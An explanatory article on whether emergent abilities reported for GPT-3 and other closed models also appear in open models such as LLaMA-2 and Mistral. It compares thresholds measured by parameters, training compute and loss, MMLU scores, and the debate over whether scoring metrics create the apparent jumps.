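# Do emergent abilities reported in GPT models also appear in open models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral?

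## Emergent abilities, model families and how scale is measured

Emergent abilities are skills that small language models lack but larger models built the same way have. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually build a model in several sizes, and performance on most tasks improves fairly steadily with size. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers reported exceptions. For example, the small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but a larger version could do it.

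Most of the early reports concerned closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private and let outsiders use the models only through their own services. From 2023 on, Meta, the French company Mistral AI, Alibaba and several research groups released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though the training data may not be public. It is hard to tell whether these models gain the same abilities in the same way, partly because "size" has more than one meaning and partly because developers have kept some of the relevant numbers secret.

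### What counts as emergent

The usual definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), is that an ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of test score against scale, the line stays flat at about the level of random guessing, then climbs well above it. The threshold is the scale at which the score first rises clearly above that level.

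Wei and colleagues also call a prompting or tuning technique emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer.

They also warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and might fall with better training data, for instance. So an open model that gains an ability at a smaller size than GPT-3 did would not contradict their account, though it would show that the GPT-3 threshold was specific to GPT-3.

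*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition and also describes the main objection to it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue that the jumps come from the choice of score, because all-or-nothing marking produces a sudden rise where a finer measure improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks the models' probability of producing the right answer was improving at small scale while the official score stayed near chance. They thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

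Another objection is that the word "emergent" overstates what happens in these models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the term for an internal reorganisation that allows a new, simpler description of a system. It also separates emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which it regards as unproven in language models. Comparisons between model families mostly measure test scores, so they are evidence about capability only. "Emergent misalignment" refers to broad bad behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, not to abilities that appear with scale.

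### Base models, chat models and prompts

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "7B" in a model's name means it has roughly seven billion of them. The model learns from text split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

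Developers then turn base models into chat models, also called instruction-tuned models. Meta has documented its method fairly well. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning the base model on example instructions and responses, then using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences between answers and uses it to guide further training. They complain that this tuning is often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce in closed products such as ChatGPT.

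The 2020 GPT-3 was a base model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with few-shot prompting, putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the model's input before the unsolved case, without changing its parameters. They called the method one-shot when the input had a single example and zero-shot when it had only an instruction. Many of the reported thresholds are for few-shot performance, so a fair comparison uses an open base model with the same kind of prompt, since asking a chat model a plain question is a somewhat different test.

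The distinction between base and chat models is also not always clear. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) report mixing instruction data into pretraining, after removing samples that overlapped with the test sets. Even the "base" Qwen models have therefore had some training in following instructions.

### The families

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe. GPT-3 is the closed family with the best published figures and is the natural baseline. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same number of tokens.

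The open family closest in design to GPT-3 is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Pythia*. They built it as a research tool and matched its token count to GPT-3's. They trained every model on the same public data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) for each. They also trained a second set of eight models on data with near-duplicates removed.

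Meta instead wanted models that need little compute to run, so it trained smaller models on far more text than was then customary (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). It trained LLaMA-2 on even more text. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a single model rather than a family. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which replaces part of each layer with eight blocks, or "experts", and sends each token through two of them. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo's data, code, training logs and hundreds of checkpoints along with its parameters (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*).

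| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, closed) | eight, 125M to 175B | 300 billion | Brown and colleagues |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | eight, 70M to 12B | about 300 billion | Biderman and colleagues |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1 trillion for the two smaller, 1.4 trillion for the two larger | Touvron and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 (Meta) | 7B, 13B, 70B; Meta held back a 34B | 2 trillion | Touvron and colleagues |
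| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 7B | not published | Jiang and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI) | 47B, of which 13B active per token | not published | Jiang and colleagues |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1.8B, 7B, 14B | 2.2, 2.4 and 3 trillion | Bai and colleagues |
| OLMo (Allen Institute) | 1B, 7B | 2 and 2.46 trillion | Groeneveld and colleagues |

Both Qwen and OLMo have since released newer generations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7B, 13B and 32B parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds new 7B and 32B models and again makes the intermediate stages of development public. Alibaba trained most of the models in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) on over 7 trillion tokens, and those in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) on over 30 trillion.

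### What the developers have not published

OpenAI stopped giving these figures after GPT-3. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) lists the architectural details of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as undisclosed.

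Comparing test scores can show that GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 can both do a task, but not that they gained the ability at the same scale, because GPT-4's position on any public measure of scale is unknown. OpenAI plotted GPT-4 alongside its own smaller models, but it set GPT-4's compute to 1 and expressed the others' compute as fractions of that. Readers can see the shape of the curve but cannot align it with other developers' curves.

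Mistral AI published its models' parameter counts but not their training token counts, so they can be compared with other models by parameters but not by training compute. Jiang and colleagues report that Mistral 7B outperforms LLaMA-2 13B on every benchmark they ran, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that advantage comes from better design, better data or longer training. There is also no smaller Mistral model to test, so researchers cannot find the size at which an ability first appears.

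According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer's transparency score has since fallen, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation of OpenAI's later models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

### The tests

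Three tests recur throughout the evidence.

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, among them mathematics, history and law.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, for which the model has to produce the final number.
- BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, from arithmetic to unscrambling words. Many papers report only a harder selection, BIG-Bench Hard.

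MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%, and a model that scores 27% may have learned nothing. Guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K, so a model that scores 5% can solve some of the problems.

Two of the three benchmarks are less useful for evaluating GPT-4. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. This is called training on the test task, and it is legitimate practice on the same type of question, not a leak of test questions. But it makes GPT-4's score a poor guide to what scale alone achieves. Portions of BIG-Bench also got into the training data by accident, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results.

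### Parameters, compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, or 4. They ignore the attention operation, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than 10% in models like theirs.

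For the 13B version of GPT-3, whose exact size is 12.85 billion parameters, the sum is 6 × 12.85 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²². The same calculation for four models gives:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 12.85 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 23 |
| GPT-3 175B | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
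| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 286 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 29 |

Parameter count and training compute can rank models in opposite order. LLaMA-2 7B has about half the parameters of GPT-3 13B but more than three times its training compute. The same is true of the largest models in the two families, where LLaMA-2 70B has 40% of the parameters of GPT-3 175B but 2.7 times the compute. Qwen 1.8B is a more extreme case, with a seventh of the parameters of GPT-3 13B but about the same training compute, roughly 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

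If LLaMA-2 7B can do something that GPT-3 first managed at 13B, the open model gained the ability with fewer parameters. It may still have needed more training compute, but LLaMA-2 has no smaller model to test for the ability. The claim that "open models gain this ability at a smaller scale" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how scale is measured. This mattered little for Wei and colleagues because, within the families they studied, compute rose roughly in step with parameters and both gave curves of similar shape. It becomes a serious problem when one family was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as another.

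Parameters can be counted in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of the 6N estimate, leaves out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that other influential work includes them. The choice matters mainly for small models. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters, for example, has only 19 million outside the embeddings. For Mixtral, the right N for training compute is the 13 billion active parameters, since the other experts aren't used for a given token.

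Compute is a better measure of scale than parameter count for most comparisons between model families, but it doesn't account for data quality. Alibaba relaxed its quality filter and enlarged the Qwen2 dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens, but *Qwen2 Technical Report* records no significant improvement in the resulting model, despite the extra compute.

Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, avoids part of this problem because it reflects model size, data and efficiency together. It is also very predictable. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, which is one reason why sudden jumps in ability surprised people. However, losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and LLaMA's has 32,000, and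 Bai and colleagues found that a Qwen token carries more text in most languages. Average error per token is therefore not the same quantity in the two families, and a count such as "2 trillion tokens" represents different amounts of text.

### Four questions about transfer

"Do the abilities transfer to open models?" is really four questions, and a family can give a different answer to each:

1. Does the ability appear in the open family at all?
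2. Does it appear at the same scale, in parameters, training compute or pretraining loss?
3. Does it appear as abruptly?
4. Does it appear in the same order relative to other abilities?

One open model that performs clearly above chance is enough to show that an ability appears in open models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B are fully usable only for this question. Comparing scale requires several sizes of both open and closed models, and a published figure for whichever unit of scale is used. In practice, this makes GPT-3 the main closed reference among OpenAI's models.

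Abruptness is harder to judge, because widely spaced models can make gradual progress look like a leap. GPT-3 has no version between 13B and 175B, and the larger model used nearly fourteen times as much compute. An ability that grew steadily across that gap would still appear as a jump on a graph. LLaMA-2 has a smaller gap between 13B and 70B. Pythia's checkpoints show progress in much finer steps, but its largest model used only about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the lowest threshold reported for GPT-3.

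The order in which abilities emerge depends least on the unit used to measure scale. Within the GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 family, every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so parameters and compute rank the models identically, and whether addition emerges before MMLU does not depend on which of the two is used. Establishing the order requires testing several abilities on the same models under the same conditions. Training on the test task can also change the order, since a developer who adds GSM8K-style problems to the pretraining data can make arithmetic emerge earlier without making the model larger.

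## The thresholds reported for GPT-3 and other closed models

The early reports of emergent abilities came mostly from five closed model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Their thresholds are the baseline for any comparison with open models, but they are less precise than they appear. Most could lie anywhere between two widely spaced model sizes, and some of the abruptness comes from how researchers scored the answers.

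### What researchers reported

The standard example of a threshold is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt before each test sum. The 6.7B model got 0.9% of the answers right, the 13B model 8.4% and the 175B model 80.4%. Most of GPT-3's scores rose more steadily. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, for instance, few-shot accuracy rose with each increase in size across the eight models, from 7% to 71%.

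Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) write in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's score on a single task is much harder to predict than its overall loss, just as one day's weather is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

Results on MMLU were similar. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 up to five solved questions on the same subject, then took as its answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. The three smaller models they tested scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The 175B model averaged 43.9%, with scores ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The largest Gopher model later reached 60%, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla.

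Wei and colleagues collected these cases and many others. The table below lists some of their thresholds, along with the next smaller model in each family, which did not have the ability.

| Ability | Family | Largest model without it | Smallest model with it | Training compute of the smallest model with it | Compute ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7B | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 |
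| 3-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29B | 68B | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 4–5 digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13B | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1B | 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1B | 70B | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62B | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

The arithmetic rows are from a BIG-Bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. In Word in Context, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The MMLU rows are not fully comparable because they cover all 57 subjects for GPT-3 but only 26 for Gopher and 30 for Chinchilla. The full list also includes techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, that began to help LaMDA only at 68B parameters.

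A model can pass a threshold in this sense and still perform poorly. GPT-3 13B is past the threshold for three-digit addition but gets eleven out of twelve sums wrong. If an open 7B model solved most of these sums, it should be compared with GPT-3 175B, the smallest GPT-3 model that does so, not with the 13B threshold.

### Missing sizes

The table lists GPT-3's MMLU threshold as 175B, but there was no GPT-3 model between 13B and 175B to test, so the ability might have appeared at 20B or at 150B. The scores only show that the threshold lies between 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute.

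LLaMA-2 7B, trained with about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, is inside the interval. If it scores well above chance on MMLU, it needed fewer parameters than GPT-3, but we can't tell whether it needed more or less compute. The largest Pythia model, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, is just below the interval, so a chance-level score would be consistent with GPT-3's results.

The interval may be even wider. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to, and took their sizes to be 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 175B. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave the four available sizes as 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B. If the later figures also apply to the models in the 2020 test, the largest GPT-3 known to fail MMLU has 6.7B parameters, and the gap in compute is a factor of 26.

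### Differences between the closed families

The closed families could share a single MMLU threshold, because the intervals overlap even though the reported thresholds vary fourfold, from 70B parameters in Chinchilla to 280B in Gopher. A threshold of, say, 50B parameters would fit GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla equally well, and so would one of 10²³ FLOPs. The reported differences could simply reflect which model sizes the developers trained.

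The arithmetic results are better evidence of a real difference. On the same test, GPT-3 was above chance at 13B parameters, while LaMDA was still near zero at 29B. Training the two models took almost the same compute, about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, so compute doesn't explain the difference either. The GPT-3 model may have done better because it was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

PaLM provides a stronger case. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B performed near chance while PaLM 62B did better. PaLM 62B had fewer parameters than either model and used slightly less training compute than GPT-3. They suggest that the cause might be PaLM's larger share of multilingual and code data or its splitting of numbers into single digits, but no one had run the expensive experiments needed to separate these causes.

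This fits their warning that the threshold "is not an immutable property of the ability", and so does a result in the paper that introduced MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, which its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. The 11B-parameter version scored 48.9%, beating GPT-3 175B, and the 60M-parameter version scored 29.3%, above all three smaller GPT-3 models.

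Failure at the largest available size also doesn't rule out success at a larger one. GPT-3 175B did no better than chance on Word in Context when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM reads in one direction too, but it did better than chance at 540B.

LaMDA gained arithmetic at a different size from GPT-3, so closed families already differed from one another before anyone tested LLaMA or Mistral. If an open family also gains arithmetic at a different size from GPT-3, its openness need not be the reason.

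### The scoring objection

Schaeffer and colleagues question whether the jumps are properties of the models at all. They start from the fact that pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token in a model with N parameters is

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as N increases. The probability p of getting a single token right is then e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But arithmetic tests usually award a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is p^L.

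For an answer of five tokens, the numbers work out as follows:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

A model that gets half its tokens right looks almost incapable of the task under exact match. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.30 to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 0.45. The right-hand column uses a measure close to token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be changed to correct the answer. This measure is linear in p, so it changes smoothly when p does.

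Small test sets make the effect worse. At p = 0.3, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 0.0024, or one in 400. On a test with 100 questions, the model would most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability.

The same reasoning makes GPT-3's three-digit addition look less dramatic. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, the scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of roughly 21%, 44% and 93%. Random guessing would get 10% of digits right, so by this estimate the 6.7B model had already made some progress. The calculation is rough, because some sums have four digits and errors in real answers aren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false, but say that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

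"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. Rescoring the same outputs by edit distance showed gradual improvement with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the paper predicted.

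Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published BIG-Bench results, using a score that divides a model family's total range of performance by its typical step from one size to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a separate list that Wei annotated by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. This figure alone would be weak evidence, since two very common metrics would account for most of the claims whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps don't appear in the other scores.

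The researchers also produced an "emergent" ability on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew, but the improvement became a jump when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some previously claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis. It explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

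### Replies to the objection

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute several of these steps. They argue that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the graphs from the larger test sets have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look flatter.

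They also consider the BIG-Bench criterion too strict. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would produce a score of 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. With only four model sizes, it is debatable whether any summary score can separate a jump from steady growth.

Results from Wei and colleagues only partly support the objection. When they rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, the jumps remained. They did find improvement in the small models' probabilities that the ordinary score missed, which supports the objection. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out its answer, this improvement also became noticeably steeper at the point where the ordinary score began to rise sharply.

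The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives a more basic reply, comparing a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many useful tasks have a similar threshold. A long calculation with one wrong step is usually useless, so a sharp rise in exact-match accuracy is a real change in what the model is good for, even if nothing inside it changed abruptly. People also often don't know how to break a task into parts whose progress they could track, so they may still be unable to predict when the rise will come.

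This seems right, and it mostly dissolves the disagreement over arithmetic. The underlying skill probably grew gradually, and reliable answers arrived suddenly.

Multiple-choice results are harder to explain with this objection, because an MMLU answer is a single letter (L = 1) and errors can't compound. Scoring could still hide progress, because only the top-rated option counts. A model might raise its probability for the correct option from 0.10 to 0.24 and still score zero if it gives another option a higher probability. Researchers can check for this by scoring the probabilities themselves, for example with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

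When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on several BIG-Bench tasks with a continuous metric, the jumps disappeared. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) still found a threshold on MMLU under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also reports that MMLU results from repeated training runs fall into two clusters, even under a continuous loss.

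Performance on multiple-choice questions may also change with scale while the average score remains no better than guessing. According to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), performance on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions below the threshold, and the two trends cancel out in the average.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. For the GPT-3 thresholds, this means that much of the arithmetic jump comes from exact-match scoring. The MMLU jump probably doesn't, but GPT-3 is poor evidence for how sharp that jump is because some model sizes are missing.

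### Comparing families under the same scoring

Researchers can compare two model families only if they score both the same way. Suppose a closed and an open family improve identically, with per-token accuracy rising from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. If one paper reports exact match for the closed family and another reports edit distance for the open one, the closed family will seem to gain the ability suddenly and the open one gradually. Readers might conclude that the emergent ability doesn't appear in open models, even though both families improved identically.

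The threshold also depends on the choice of score. If a score of 5% counts as clearly above zero, a model reaches it on five-token answers when p, the probability of getting each token right, is about 0.55. On one-token answers it needs only p = 0.05, which a much smaller model could reach.

Switching all models to a finer measure only partly solves the problem, because edit distance counted in tokens depends on how a model family splits text. PaLM treats each digit as a separate token, so one wrong digit counts as one error. In a family that groups digits, one wrong token may include several wrong digits. Exact match on the final answer avoids this problem but exaggerates jumps. For arithmetic, it would be sensible to report both exact match and the share of correct digits.

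Comparisons between models also need matching prompts, because changing the prompt can greatly change the same model's score. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 13B on two-digit addition, it got 15% of the problems right with only an instruction, 73% with one solved example and 56% with fifty.

A test may favour one model family over another. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods, GPT-3 did not rise above chance at any size, while Gopher exceeded chance by more than 20 percentage points at 280B parameters. But TruthfulQA's questions were chosen adversarially against GPT-3, so other families may do better partly because the questions did not target them.

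## Published scores of LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Mistral beside those of GPT-3

Comparing published scores is the simplest way to check the GPT-3 thresholds against open models. On MMLU, open models with 7 billion parameters do well, while GPT-3 models of that size scored no better than chance. But Meta trained its 7B models with more compute than OpenAI used for the GPT-3 models that scored at chance. Arithmetic is harder to compare, because Meta and Mistral AI published no scores for plain sums and because their models split numbers into tokens differently from GPT-3.

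### MMLU scores by size

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the GPT-3 scores below, and the other scores come from the developers' papers. All the scores are few-shot, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed the GPT-3 model sizes, and their figures may be too high for the three smaller models. Training compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

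| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 35.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 57.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 |
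| LLaMA-2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8 |
| LLaMA-2 34B (not released) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 |
| Mistral 7B | unknown | 60.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | unknown | 70.6 |

The ability clearly appears in open models. Even the weakest of these, LLaMA 7B, scores ten points above chance. The test has about 14,000 questions, so a model that guessed would rarely score more than one point above or below 25%. Crowd workers without special training averaged 34.5%, about the same as LLaMA 7B, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 90%.

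LLaMA 13B has about a thirteenth of GPT-3 175B's parameters and used about a quarter of its training compute. Touvron and colleagues say that it outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and their tables support this, though many of the margins are small. On MMLU, it leads in the humanities, the social sciences and the "other" category but trails slightly in science and mathematics (35.8% to 36.7%). It scores higher on five of the seven common-sense benchmarks that have scores for both models. Its lead is large on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions (78.1% to 60.5%), and under one point on HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose a sensible ending to a passage.

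Mistral 7B beats LLaMA-2 13B on MMLU by about five points, with roughly half the parameters. Jiang and colleagues estimated that it performs like a LLaMA-2 model more than three times its size on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU. On factual knowledge, they estimated that it matches a model only 1.9 times its size, which they attribute to the limited number of facts that a small model can store. When they ran both models again for the Mixtral paper, Mistral 7B scored 62.5% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and LLaMA-2 13B scored 64.0%, an exception to their earlier claim that Mistral 7B wins on every benchmark.

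### The threshold as a parameter count

GPT-3's reported MMLU threshold is above 13B parameters and no higher than 175B. LLaMA 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B are below that range but score well above chance, so the threshold doesn't hold for these families.

Uncertainty about the GPT-3 sizes doesn't change this. The two published lists of sizes disagree about which GPT-3 model is which, but the model each one lists as 6.7B scored 26% or less. LLaMA 7B also has 6.7 billion parameters and scored 35%, though Meta trained it on over three times as much text.

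Many other open models of similar size do no better than GPT-3 did. In the LLaMA-2 paper, Touvron and colleagues list 26.8% for MosaicML's MPT-7B and 26.2% for Falcon-7B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They used the higher of their own result and any published one, so a harsh test is unlikely to explain the low scores. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) reports scores between 26.6% and 28.1% for four open models with 3 billion parameters. OPT-30B, an earlier open model from Meta, scored 26.1%.

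Open models with about 7 billion parameters score from 26% to 60% on MMLU, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of whether a model can do the test.

### The threshold as training compute

LLaMA-2 7B's training compute falls within the GPT-3 interval of 2.3 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so its success is consistent with the GPT-3 results.

The same is true of the other LLaMA models. A model would contradict the GPT-3 interval if it scored clearly above chance with less than 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or stayed at chance with more than 3.1 × 10²³. No model in the table does either. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens, like LLaMA-2, would fall below the interval only if it had fewer than about 1.9 billion parameters, and Meta released no LLaMA-2 model that small.

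Mistral 7B can't be placed exactly, but it would fall inside the interval if Mistral AI trained it on between about 0.55 and 7.4 trillion tokens. That range is wide enough that the model is probably inside the interval.

A straight line through the scores of the two smallest LLaMA models, plotted against the logarithm of compute, falls to chance (25%) at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, almost exactly the compute of GPT-3 13B. This is only a rough hint of where LLaMA's threshold might be, because two points are too few to trust the line and the real curve probably flattens near chance. Still, nothing here suggests that LLaMA needed far less compute than GPT-3 to gain the ability.

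Compute doesn't fully explain the scores either. Google's closed PaLM 8B scored 25.4%, according to the LLaMA paper. Google trained PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B on the same number of tokens, so Wei and colleagues' compute figure for PaLM 62B implies about 3.7 × 10²² FLOPs for PaLM 8B. This is only 7% less than for LLaMA 7B, which scored ten points higher. Something else, perhaps the training data, must account for most of that gap.

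The LLaMA models are more efficient than GPT-3 when measured by the compute needed to match GPT-3 175B's score of 43.9%, rather than to rise above chance. LLaMA 13B and LLaMA-2 7B both exceed that score with about a quarter of the compute. But GPT-3 175B is easy to beat on this measure because OpenAI trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and later work on Chinchilla showed that a smaller model trained on more text makes better use of the same compute.

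At around 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, the open LLaMA 65B falls between two closed models:

| Model | Parameters | Open or closed | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280B | closed | 60.0 |
| LLaMA | 65B | open | 63.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | closed | 67.5 |

Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA trails Chinchilla because they used only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google used up to 2 TB of books. If they are right, openness affects this gap only indirectly, through the data a developer is willing or able to use.

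### What "does not transfer" can mean

LLaMA-2 7B's success shows that the GPT-3 threshold, measured in parameters, does not transfer to open models. This matters in practice because the number of parameters largely determines what hardware a model needs. These scores don't support the same conclusion about a threshold measured in compute.

The failures of MPT-7B and OPT-30B do not show that the ability fails to transfer to open models. GPT-3 also failed at 6.7B, and it had no model near 30B to compare with OPT-30B. An open model's failure is evidence against transfer only if that model is larger than the GPT-3 model that succeeded, or was trained with more compute.

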